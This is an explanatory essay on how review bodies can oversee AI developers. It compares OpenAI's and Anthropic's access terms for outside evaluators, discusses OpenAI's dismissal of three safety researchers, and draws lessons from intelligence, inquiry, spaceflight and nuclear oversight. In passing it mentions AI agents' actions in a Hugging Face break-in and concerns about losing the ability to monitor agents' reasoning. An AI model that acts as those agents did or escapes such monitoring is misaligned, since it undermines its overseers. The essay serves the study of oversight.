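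OpenAI limits assessors' contact with staff more tightly than Anthropic appears to. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees and follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to people the company has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Anthropic compares METR's access with that of its own risk teams, which suggests that METR can read whatever internal messages those teams can.

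Apollo also needs an attestation, a formal confirmation from OpenAI, before it can publish anything it learned in conversation with staff, unless it can establish the point independently. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms, which allow Apollo to disclose that OpenAI refused an attestation and to explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may redact evidence that supports a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

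An attestation can stop Apollo from publishing office gossip as fact. But combined with the approved list, it gives OpenAI influence over who talks to the assessors and which of their remarks become public. An engineer outside the list could not report a manager in confidence through Apollo, because OpenAI would find out that the engineer had contacted Apollo.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

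Critics compare these terms with the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' tasks were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees can point out what outsiders have missed.

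Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. It also objects that OpenAI gave each assessor different terms. This second objection seems weaker because the tasks differ, but the different terms make the arrangements harder to compare.

thezvi welcomes all four projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For anyone designing a review body, this is the most important criticism. The assessors will study models, tests and monitoring systems, and could all do excellent work without finding out whether a manager broke a rule.

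In a reply reported by NPR, OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and have a way to obtain statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

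The reply is reasonable as a description of a pilot, which OpenAI started voluntarily. But the lack of an industry standard does not explain the gap between the terms and Altman's promise, because the promise itself set a standard.

The assessors' findings will be better evidence than the announcements. If the projects began when OpenAI announced them, Transluce's six-week project would end around the turn of the year and Apollo's four-month one in March 2027. Outside evaluators have already had some effect elsewhere. NPR credits their work with drawing attention to how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development.

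### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job".

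Balesni, who had worked on the same investigation, gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), another NPR report, he wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

The three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. They also wrote that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. Balesni, they wrote, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety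 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak believes he was really fired for repeatedly warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

OpenAI denies this. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the letter that it is important to keep models open to monitoring, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors, which they announced five weeks later.

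*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal, which first reported that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI declined to describe the violations publicly, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. That may be fair to the people concerned, but it means outsiders can't tell which account is right.

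An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know how to avoid doing the same, so the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. Even if OpenAI's reasons were sound, its assessors may now hear less from staff.

A review body should have the developer tell all staff in writing, before the first interview, what they may discuss with members. The notice should also promise that nobody will suffer for answering within those limits, and name someone who can quickly decide whether a document is safe to share, so that engineers don't have to guess.

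### What evaluators ask for

METR published its own proposal for access on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. According to the Reuters report, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones quotes a passage saying that, for experiments on unreleased models, evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

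Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to this. The evaluators have access comparable to that of the company's risk teams and can write openly about limits and redactions, but their access excludes model architecture, which could matter for some experiments. OpenAI's terms fall further short. Apollo can explain its limits, which meets the request for openness, but its interviews are not private in METR's sense if OpenAI has to approve the contact. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task there is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR proposed.

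METR's report on the break-in meets the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum condition on financial disclosure because it discloses both the refusal of payment and the free credits. Goodfire should be similarly open about its dealings with OpenAI. According to a report in The Information, cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Readers of Goodfire's findings should know this even though the sale never happened.

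An evaluator can meet a disclosure requirement and still see almost nothing. METR set a higher standard for investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish the facts, look for the root cause, including whether training encouraged the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The six days at OpenAI produced a detailed account of what the agents did, but the cause and the remedies still need independent examination.

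### Working on the developer's computers

METR's staff at Anthropic use company hardware in company offices. This helps protect secrets, but it could also let the company see what the evaluators search for and whom they contact. A similar problem arose between the CIA and the US Senate, when CIA employees improperly accessed the files of Senate staff who were investigating the agency on a computer network it had provided.

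In 2009 the Senate's intelligence committee began investigating how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The CIA insisted that the investigators read its files in a building it provided, on a computer network it had set up, though it agreed to leave them a private area for their own work. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, told the Senate in March 2014 that CIA staff had twice removed documents after making them available, about 870 in February 2010 and about 50 that May. She said the agency first denied this, then blamed its technicians, and then claimed that the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied.

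The investigators also found drafts of an internal CIA review that, according to Feinstein, supported some of their most serious findings. The CIA suspected that the investigators had no right to these drafts. In January 2014 its director, John Brennan, told Feinstein that agency staff had searched the investigators' computers.

The CIA's inspector general concluded that July that five employees had improperly accessed the private area or arranged for others to do so. He also found that security staff had searched the investigators' emails, and that a complaint to the Justice Department about the investigators was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. A board he appointed later recommended no punishment, partly because the CIA and the committee had never agreed what should happen if someone suspected a security breach.

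The Senate committee could hold hearings and influence the CIA's budget. A developer's review body has no such power, so it has a greater need for an advance agreement. The developer can't reasonably promise never to check for leaks, but it can promise not to look at members' searches, notes or messages without the written consent of a named outsider. If the developer suspects a leak, the outsider can have the relevant files preserved while both sides make their case.

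Members should write their notes and drafts on their own machines. They should also keep a list of every document they receive, with a hash of each, so they can prove that a file has disappeared or changed. The Senate investigators noticed the removals because they had already worked with the documents. Feinstein said they later printed part of the internal review and locked it in a safe in the committee's own offices.

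Reviewers pursuing a suspicion about specific managers should also avoid typing it into a system that those managers control. METR analysed the Hugging Face records with OpenAI's model on OpenAI's service, so OpenAI might have been able to read the investigators' questions as they asked them, though nothing in METR's account suggests that it did.

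## Staffing the body: does borrowing the developer's people compromise it?

If a developer employs a review body's staff, it could learn what the reviewers are doing without monitoring their computers. The staff also do most of the body's work. At the rate used earlier, five members working 20 days a year each contribute 100 days, while four full-time staff working 220 days each contribute 880, about 90% of the total.

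### What the secretariat controls

The secretariat finds the documents and sets the agenda, so a member who receives sixty pages one week before a meeting can question what is in them but not what the staff left out. The staff also write the first draft of the report, and members tend to argue about its wording instead of starting again. If the draft describes a missed safety test as a scheduling error, a member who thinks it was negligence has to persuade the others to change the description.

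Small differences in staff judgement can add up, even when nobody hides anything. Suppose one memo in the developer's files shows that a manager ignored a warning. The memo reaches the public only if the staff find it in a search, put it in the members' file and keep it in the report. If the chance of that is 90% at each stage, the memo gets through about 73% of the time. If the staff are slightly more forgiving and the chance is 80%, that falls to about 51%, and the members can't tell the difference.

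Members can partly protect themselves by writing the questions themselves, asking for a list of rejected documents and reading some of the raw files. But the less time they have, the more they depend on the staff.

### Four kinds of staff

People with inside knowledge can join a review in several ways, and the risks depend on who controls their careers.

| Who does the work | Who controls their next job | What they bring | Main risk |
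|---|---|---|---|
| Secondee from the reviewed developer | The developer | Knowledge of its systems, people and records | Sparing future managers, or telling them what the body is looking for |
| Secondee from a rival | A competitor | Technical skill and a standard of comparison | Taking secrets home, or judging with the rival's interests in mind |
| Former employee of the developer | The review body, then the job market | Much of the same knowledge, though it goes out of date | Old friendships, grudges and past work |
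| The body's own staff, working inside the developer | The review body | Daily contact without a career at the company | Gradually adopting the company's view |

Someone on loan from a rival developer might be harsh to damage a competitor, or lenient because their own company will be reviewed next. The body's own staff are the safest choice, but they can still grow too close to the people they see every day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long dealt with this by limiting its resident inspectors, who work full time at a power plant, to seven years at one site.

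### How a loan could bias a review

The most obvious pressure on a secondee is that she has to return to the developer. If she writes that a vice-president ignored a warning, she may be working for him six months later. Even if nobody threatens her, she can guess that a harsh report would hurt her chances of promotion. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers would give her another reason for caution.

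Loyalty could affect her even if her job were safe. She knows how hard her colleagues worked, and may accept an explanation that a stranger would check. She may also share their idea of what is normal. If her team has always skipped a certain test before small releases, it may not occur to her to mention it.

Some secondees will find their own work in the files. An engineer who helped design a monitoring system shouldn't judge whether it should have caught an attack. She may honestly remember good reasons for each decision, but the body needs someone else to test those reasons.

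Information can also leak back to the developer. A secondee who keeps her company account and has lunch with her old team can accidentally reveal what the body is reviewing. Even asking where last spring's access logs are could alert a manager. The body would then lose the advantage of choosing its cases in secret.

The influence of an employee borrowed from the developer is hardest to detect in the drafting. She could put the developer's explanation next to every criticism, or recommend further study where the evidence already supports a finding. Each edit might be defensible by itself, and the board's members would see only the finished text.

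### The case for borrowing staff

The best argument for borrowing the developer's staff is that outsiders waste time and miss things. A large developer keeps its records in many systems, under code names that mean nothing to a newcomer. METR's investigators at OpenAI didn't learn until their third visit that a name in the messages belonged to an AI agent. Someone who knew the project might have told them sooner.

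An employee may also already have permission to read about unreleased models or government contracts, whereas a new recruit could wait months for security clearance. That delay matters most after an incident, when memories fade and systems delete old logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests another way to protect the most sensitive material, by showing it to only part of the outside team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. But those people still need to understand what they are reading.

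Skilled outsiders are scarce and expensive. At the salaries leading developers pay, two experienced engineers could use up most of the $500,000 budget in the earlier example. Lending two of its own engineers for six months costs the developer much less than recruiting them would cost the body.

An insider may even be a sharper critic than an outsider, because she knows which explanations are excuses. Some insiders will also volunteer because something at the company worries them.

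These are good arguments for using the developer's employees, but only the shortage of skilled people requires placing them in the secretariat. An employee can explain code names and locate records as a guide who openly still works for the company, but a guide doesn't do the analysis. The board must therefore decide which tasks a secondee should do, and the experience of other fields helps to answer that question.

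There is no public record of an AI review body whose secretariat is on loan from the developer it reviews, though one may exist, since developers publish little about who staffs such reviews. The closest documented arrangements, such as embedded evaluators, use outsiders employed by another organisation. The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from intelligence, public inquiries, spaceflight and nuclear power, none of which has quite the same mix of commercial secrecy and voluntary oversight.

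### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

The Intelligence and Security Committee of Britain's Parliament has spent more than a decade trying to move its staff out of the Cabinet Office, a department it oversees. Its nine members, drawn from both houses, scrutinise MI5, MI6, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the intelligence work of several departments. The civil servants in its small office take their instructions from the committee, but the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, has employed the committee's staff since 1994.

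This became a conflict in 2013, when the committee began to oversee two units inside the Cabinet Office, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), both sides agreed that the staff should leave the Cabinet Office. Moving them to Parliament proved impossible, so the government promised safeguards until the two sides could find another solution. The committee writes that these promises "have been completely ignored in recent years" and that its staff have faced "exceptional pressure", which it does not describe.

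The cuts are easier to check. In 2013 the committee had the equivalent of 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of £1.84 million. For 2024/25 the Cabinet Office allowed it nine posts and £1.425 million, and the following year its budget fell to £1.363 million. Meanwhile, the two Cabinet Office units grew from about 150 staff to about 350. The committee went from one post for every ten people in those units to one for every 39, and it also oversees several much larger organisations.

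The number of people in post fell even further, to the lowest level in more than 20 years. This was partly because of the Cabinet Office's cuts, but the jobs were also hard to fill because staff had to work in the office and had less freedom over leave and working patterns than other civil servants.

The committee says that problems with its staff, money and remit at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions. This is strong evidence of lost capacity, although it comes from one side of the dispute. The committee does not claim in its annual report that the Cabinet Office changed a finding. In a report on China published during the same period, it called the government's resources for countering the threat completely inadequate, so its staff do not seem to have been protecting the government.

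The committee's appearance of independence was badly damaged. The Record's *British intelligence facing 'oversight crisis' from government interference* reports that in May 2025 the committee's chair, Lord Beamish, accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards. A Cabinet Office minister answered in September that established processes were in place to manage conflicts of interest, according to *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records.

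Such an arrangement invites suspicion, as a small difference in wording shows. The annual report complains of "continued interference by the Cabinet Office". The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (2025), issued with it, makes the same complaint but refers to "continued involvement". The softer wording may have been a courtesy, since relations had improved by then, and the notice still criticises the Cabinet Office's control over staff. But the committee's press officer had a Cabinet Office email address, so a sceptical reader could suspect that the Cabinet Office influenced the wording.

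The dispute has eased since the committee met the prime minister in July 2025, its first such meeting in more than ten years. The government approved a temporary increase of 15 posts. A previous deputy prime minister had agreed to the same increase before the 2024 election, but officials had not acted on it. In February 2026 Beamish told the House of Lords that talks about moving the staff out of the Cabinet Office were continuing, and he defended the staff as dedicated and hard-working (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Mandelson*, 2026).

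On 20 April the minister Dan Jarvis said the Cabinet Office had agreed to the budget increase and was working with the committee "to identify the best operating model for the future", according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). The staff's position was still unsettled 13 years after both sides agreed they should move. The committee wants a separate legal body to employ them, which would probably require a change in the law.

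The harm came from the employer's power over posts and money, and Beamish never accused these staff of disloyalty. They were not strictly secondees, but a developer could weaken a secretariat of loyal secondees in the same way, by failing to replace those who leave. The body should therefore decide how many staff it needs and hold the money for them in advance. Its budget should also rise with the developer's size, because AI companies can grow much faster than government departments.

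### The Iraq Inquiry's secretary

The Iraq Inquiry took its most senior official from an office whose work it was examining. The government set up the inquiry in 2009, under the retired civil servant Sir John Chilcot, to study Britain's part in the Iraq war and its aftermath. Its secretary, Margaret Aldred, had been deputy head of the Cabinet Office's foreign and defence policy secretariat since 2004. She joined after the 2003 invasion, but the inquiry covered events up to July 2009, including nearly five years of the office's work while she was there.

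Critics, including the journalist Chris Ames, objected that someone so close to the policy should not run the inquiry's staff, both because of how it looked and because that person might be reviewing their own work.

Aldred's background did not obviously soften the inquiry's final report, published in July 2016. The inquiry concluded that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options for disarming Iraq, that ministers had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty, and that planning for the aftermath was wholly inadequate.

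The report was also severe about the years when Aldred worked on Iraq. In 2007 British forces in Basra made a deal with a militia that had been attacking them, and the inquiry called it humiliating that this had seemed the best option available. Nobody has produced evidence that an earlier draft was harsher, though one could have been.

The government influenced the inquiry more visibly through its control of classified documents. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, had the final say on their release, and appointing a different inquiry secretary would not have changed that. The argument over publishing Tony Blair's notes to President George W. Bush lasted for years.

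### NASA and the Columbia board

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. NASA activated an investigation board the same day, under a plan it had written after losing Challenger in 1986. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, appointed Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, as chair. Under the original arrangements, NASA was to supply the board's support staff, and the agency's chief engineer served as executive secretary.

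Members of Congress complained at a hearing on 12 February that the board's charter did not guarantee its independence. NASA revised the charter, and the board recruited its own staff and gained clearer control over its report. Gehman also asked NASA to take managers involved in Columbia's flight off the teams supporting the investigation. NASA resisted at first but then replaced them. This change was particularly important because those managers would otherwise have helped investigate their own decisions.

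The board kept using NASA's people. According to its final report, published in August 2003, its 13 members had a staff of more than 120 and the help of about 400 NASA engineers, who knew the shuttle better than anyone else. Five members recruited from outside government also went onto NASA's payroll. This allowed the board to meet in private, because the federal law that requires advisory committees to hold open meetings does not apply to committees made up entirely of government employees.

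Although that arrangement looked bad, the board's findings were harsh. It concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the insulating foam that struck the wing. Scott Hubbard, a board member who ran NASA's Ames Research Center, made one of the most important contributions. He led the tests of whether foam could have caused the damage, which the shuttle programme's manager had publicly doubted in the first week. In July 2003 his team fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

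Hubbard was a NASA employee, but his centre did not run the shuttle programme. He therefore had an insider's knowledge without having to judge his own decisions. An employee seconded from the developer could have a similar advantage if she came from a part of the company with no role in the project under review.

NASA's early control had no proven effect on the board's findings, because the first charter was in force too briefly to show what the board would have concluded under it. But that control made people doubt the board from the start, and Gehman had to spend part of the first month of an urgent investigation on the board's independence.

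### Borrowing from other nuclear plants

Nuclear operators avoid part of this problem by borrowing most of their reviewers from other plants. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, sends teams to inspect its members' plants for a few weeks at a time. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has organised similar reviews in the United States since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

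An experienced nuclear operator can walk round another plant and quickly notice poor maintenance or a careless control room, and she doesn't have to go back to work for the managers she criticises. The political scientist Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that nuclear companies also have a reason to be strict with each other, because an accident at one plant can turn the public and regulators against them all.

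The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how strict these reviewers can be. The US regulator closed it in March 1987 after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute had already raised concerns about the plant, and in early 1988 it sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment of the company's management. The owner's chairman and president left soon afterwards. The regulator's order had put far more pressure on the company than the institute's earlier private criticism, but the reviewers were willing to criticise.

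Reviewers from the same industry can share its blind spots. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the World Association of Nuclear Operators added more on emergency preparedness and severe accidents to its reviews. This suggests that its earlier reviews had paid these subjects too little attention, though not that borrowed staff had softened their findings. The association gives its reports to the plants and generally doesn't publish them. Outsiders therefore can't compare the findings with what later went wrong, which makes the system look less independent than it may be.

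The International Atomic Energy Agency also uses a plant employee in its safety reviews of nuclear plants. This "host plant peer" attends the visiting team's meetings, helps the team find its way around and corrects misunderstandings, but the visitors make the assessment. A review body could use a developer's employee in much the same way.

Borrowing staff from rivals would be harder in AI than in nuclear power. Nuclear companies often serve different areas and can share safety methods without losing customers, but AI developers compete directly and would gain a lot from seeing each other's training methods. AI developers do share some of the nuclear industry's fear of accidents, since a disaster at one company could bring strict regulation for everyone. Staff borrowed from a rival would be most suitable for work that reveals few secrets, such as checking whether the company's employees followed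 its incident procedures.

### What studies of job moves add

None of these cases has a second review by different staff to compare with the first. Such comparisons are possible in research on the "revolving door", the movement of people between companies and the bodies that judge them. The results depend on what sort of performance helps a person get the next job.

In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to join companies they had rated. They tracked how the agency's rating of the future employer changed, relative to another agency's rating of the same company, before the analyst moved. If only the departing analyst's rating improved, that would suggest favouritism, because both ratings should have improved if the company had become healthier.

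"Revolving Doors on Wall Street" found that credit analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no evidence that they inflated the ratings of other companies. Analysts who were lenient in general would have inflated those ratings too, so the prospect of a particular job is the more likely explanation. This is worrying for a review body because the only company a secondee reviews is her future employer.

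*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found a similar bias among US patent examiners. It estimated that examiners granted over 10% more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms where an examiner might have wanted to work, so it did not depend on a job offer.

A study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US financial law, suggests the opposite. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant.

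Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had, on the whole, been tougher in these cases. DeHaan and colleagues favour the explanation that lawyers impress such firms by winning difficult cases. But they found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington, so the incentive to be tough may not work everywhere.

The two kinds of result are compatible. An analyst who gives a company a low rating annoys a possible employer, whereas a lawyer who wins a case against a company shows her skill to a different firm that might hire her. A developer's secondee is more like the analyst, since she returns to the company she reviews. Her managers might admire tough work, but it would be risky for her to rely on that.

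Permanent job moves are imperfect evidence about secondment. A secondee already has a job and may mainly fear losing it, whereas the analysts and lawyers were competing for new ones. She also knows from the first day where she will work next, which most of the analysts and lawyers could only guess. This could put her under more pressure, though a guaranteed return might also make her feel safe enough to speak.

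Bias is also harder to measure in a secretariat than in a credit rating. A rating has one author or a small team, and it can be compared with a second agency's rating. A secretariat's influence is spread over searches, files and drafts, and may never appear in a number. These studies give good reason to expect that some secondees will favour their employer, but they can't show how often or by how much.

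On this evidence, borrowing the developer's staff always makes a review body look less independent. Whether it also changes the findings probably depends on who makes the judgements, so the borrowed staff should supply knowledge and skill while other people choose the evidence and write the conclusions.

### A secretariat of four

Suppose a review body has a secretariat of four. The body employs two of them, an investigator and the head, who is a former auditor. The developer has lent the other two, a safety engineer from the team that tests new models and a security analyst from the team that runs the company's logs. The four are reviewing a decision to let an unreleased model change its own training code.

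| Task | What the secondees may do | What the body's own staff must do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the case | Nothing | Advise the members, who decide |
| Explaining systems and code names | Both may help | Write down the explanation and check it against the records |
| Searching the logs | The analyst may run searches | Write the search terms and keep a copy of every result |
| Choosing documents for the members | Both may suggest additions | Make the choice and list the documents they reject |
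| Interviewing employees | Nothing | Ask the questions and keep the notes private |
| Technical analysis | Both may work on systems that their own teams did not build or run | Have an outsider repeat the parts that matter most |
| Writing the report | Both may draft descriptions of how the systems work | Write the findings and recommendations |
| Agreeing redactions | Nothing | Negotiate with the developer on the members' instructions |

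The engineer may explain how her team tests models, but she can't judge whether those tests were good enough to justify the decision. The analyst may search the logs, but if someone suspects they are incomplete, checking them would mean investigating her own team. The body would then need an outside specialist, even if that delayed the report.

Neither secondee should attend interviews. An employee is unlikely to criticise a manager in front of someone who may soon work for that manager again. Secondees also shouldn't handle confidential reports from staff or know who made them.

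Secondees may have to do some of the sorting when there are many documents, so the body's own staff should check what they reject. Suppose two secondees set aside 300 documents as irrelevant, and an investigator reads 60 of these at random. If 15 of the 300 are important, she has about a 97% chance of finding at least one. If only one is important, her chance of finding it is 20%. This check would catch secondees who are habitually lenient but probably not the removal of one damaging memo, so the body should also run its most important searches without them.

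The body should pay the secondees' salaries from its own fund for the length of the loan. This doesn't remove the employer's influence, but it prevents the developer from using bonuses to reward helpful work. Any shares they already hold should continue to vest, or become theirs to keep, on the original schedule. A member would have to sell such shares, but applying that rule to a six-month loan would discourage most volunteers. The shares are another reason to keep secondees away from the findings.

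The head of the secretariat should manage both secondees and write their appraisals. During the loan, their managers at the developer should discuss only practical matters with them, such as leave and the date of return. The developer should need the members' consent to recall a secondee early, but the members should be able to send one back at any time. Both secondees should use the body's computers and lose access to the developer's internal chat, except through a supervised account for work that needs it.

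Before the loan starts, the developer should promise in writing that secondees can return to jobs of equal rank and pay. They should also be able to choose a different team if the report criticises their old one. This promise is hard to enforce because a company can always find another explanation for a missed promotion. The body's appointing group should therefore compare secondees' pay and promotions with those of similar colleagues for two years and, with the secondee's permission, publish any unexplained difference. Britain's experience with the Cabinet Office shows what can happen to safeguards that nobody outside the department can enforce.

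The public report should name the developer as the secondees' employer, describe their former roles and list the tasks they did. If any of them had to step aside, it should give the reason. The secondees' names can stay private if publishing them would expose them to harassment. Readers can then judge how much the report depends on borrowed staff.

Secondees can't serve a normal cooling-off period, because they remain the developer's employees. The body can instead restrict their work during and after the loan. A secondee shouldn't analyse any project she worked on in the previous two years. For a year after she returns, she shouldn't help write the developer's response to the report or manage anyone who gave evidence to the body. She must also keep the body's confidential information from her managers, and the developer should agree never to ask her for it.

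The developer will also want to check the draft for mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. The head of the secretariat should send the draft to a named contact at the company and record every change it requests. If the secondees passed comments back informally, the members would have no record of what the company asked for.

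These rules give most of the sensitive work to the two permanent staff, so a secretariat of four that includes two secondees has much less capacity than it seems to. The members should plan each review so that the head and the investigator could finish it with outside specialists if the developer took both secondees back. They should also start recruiting permanent replacements early.

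## Publishing findings and making the developer respond

The board has no veto, so the developer can carry on as before after receiving its report. But its members can publish their findings, demand a written reply, count the developer's refusals, alert people with power over the company, and resign.

Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The same is true of a review body, and the developer can weaken each of its tools.

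| Tool | What makes it effective | How the developer can blunt it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | A fixed date, and a text that only the members can change | Redact the evidence, or delay its approval of the redactions |
| Requiring a written reply | A deadline, and a separate answer to each recommendation | Agree in principle, or present old work as a response |
| Counting refusals | An agreed definition of a refusal, and readers who care | Accept everything and do little |
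| Alerting directors or a regulator | A right to approach them directly, with evidence | Insist that the evidence is confidential |
| Resigning | Publicly stated reasons, and several members leaving together | Bind members to silence, or replace them quickly |

The most important readers of a board's findings may be the developer's own employees. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that public criticism works partly because companies fear their staff will decide they work for the bad guys and leave. He is campaigning for more such criticism and doesn't measure its effect, but the argument is plausible in an industry where skilled people can easily find another job.

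A developer's written reply is useful only if the recommendation is precise. A developer can agree to "strengthen monitoring" and change almost nothing. Members can check in April whether it complied if they ask it to switch on logging for every contractor platform by 1 March and send them the first month's records.

Directors can overrule managers, but they may have approved the decision under review. At Anthropic, the review board's members could also take a finding to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Yoshino and Lemos criticise the Trust for being almost entirely opaque. Its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders have little-understood powers to override it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how free the trustees would be to act on a serious finding.

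A regulator can impose penalties, but a confidentiality agreement may stop board members from contacting one, and whistleblower laws mostly protect employees. The board's terms should therefore name the agencies that members may contact and the findings they may report, such as a serious incident that the developer has concealed.

In the United States, the regulator may also be less independent than it was. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* describes how the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 decision that had protected the heads of some agencies from dismissal by the president. A president who favoured a developer could now more easily remove an official who acted on the board's warning.

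### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has heard cases since 2020, longer than any comparable body. It now has 20 members (Oversight Board, 2026).

Meta funds the Board through a trust and can't take back what it has paid in, so managers who dislike a ruling can't cancel the Board's budget. Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the Board's code of conduct but not for an unwelcome decision. However, Meta appoints the trustees and can decline to add more money when the trust runs low.

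Users and Meta can both submit cases, and the Board chooses which to hear. *Meta's Oversight Board*, an academic assessment, explains that a panel of five, with at least one member from the region concerned, considers evidence from the user, Meta, outside experts and the public. Yoshino told Lawfare, a website on law and security, that the Board judges Meta's decisions by the company's own standards and by international human rights law. He compared the company's rules to statutes and the Board's work to judicial review.

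Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. It must respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations within 60 days, but it doesn't have to follow them. In June 2023, for example, the Board told Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

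The binding rulings directly affect very few people. An earlier article in Lawfare counted 53 rulings from nearly 3 million appeals. The Board had overturned Meta's decision in nearly 80% of those rulings, but it looks for difficult cases, so the figure doesn't measure how often Meta is wrong overall. The article gives the Board more credit for exposing inconsistent policies. Paolo Carozza, now a co-chair, said the Board had revealed things the company would have preferred to keep hidden.

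Most of the Board's practical influence therefore has to come from its recommendations. Writing for Meta, Louise Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the company had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025. One recommendation led Meta to improve the notices it sends users when it removes their posts after a government reports them as illegal. Over a year, the share of users notified rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

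The Oversight Board says Meta has adopted about three quarters of its recommendations. According to *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, that figure includes every recommendation that led the company to agree to "at least some changes", so doing a tenth of what the Board asked would count the same as doing all of it. The Board's own reports distinguish more carefully between recommendations that Meta has proved it carried out and those it only says it carried out. A review body for AI should do the same, and should check a few of the claimed changes itself.

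### When Meta withheld information

The Board made its most serious complaint about access in October 2021, over a system called cross-check. Facebook (now Meta) used it to give posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before moderators removed them. The company didn't mention cross-check when it asked the Board to rule on its suspension of Donald Trump, and disclosed it only when the Board asked whether his account had gone through ordinary moderation. On another occasion, it told the Board that cross-check applied to only "a small number of decisions".

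In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal used leaked documents to report that cross-check covered millions of users. The Board then said that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming". The company acknowledged that its description of cross-check could seem misleading, agreed to share documents about the system and asked the Board to review it. The Board published 32 recommendations in December 2022, and Meta accepted most of them at least in part.

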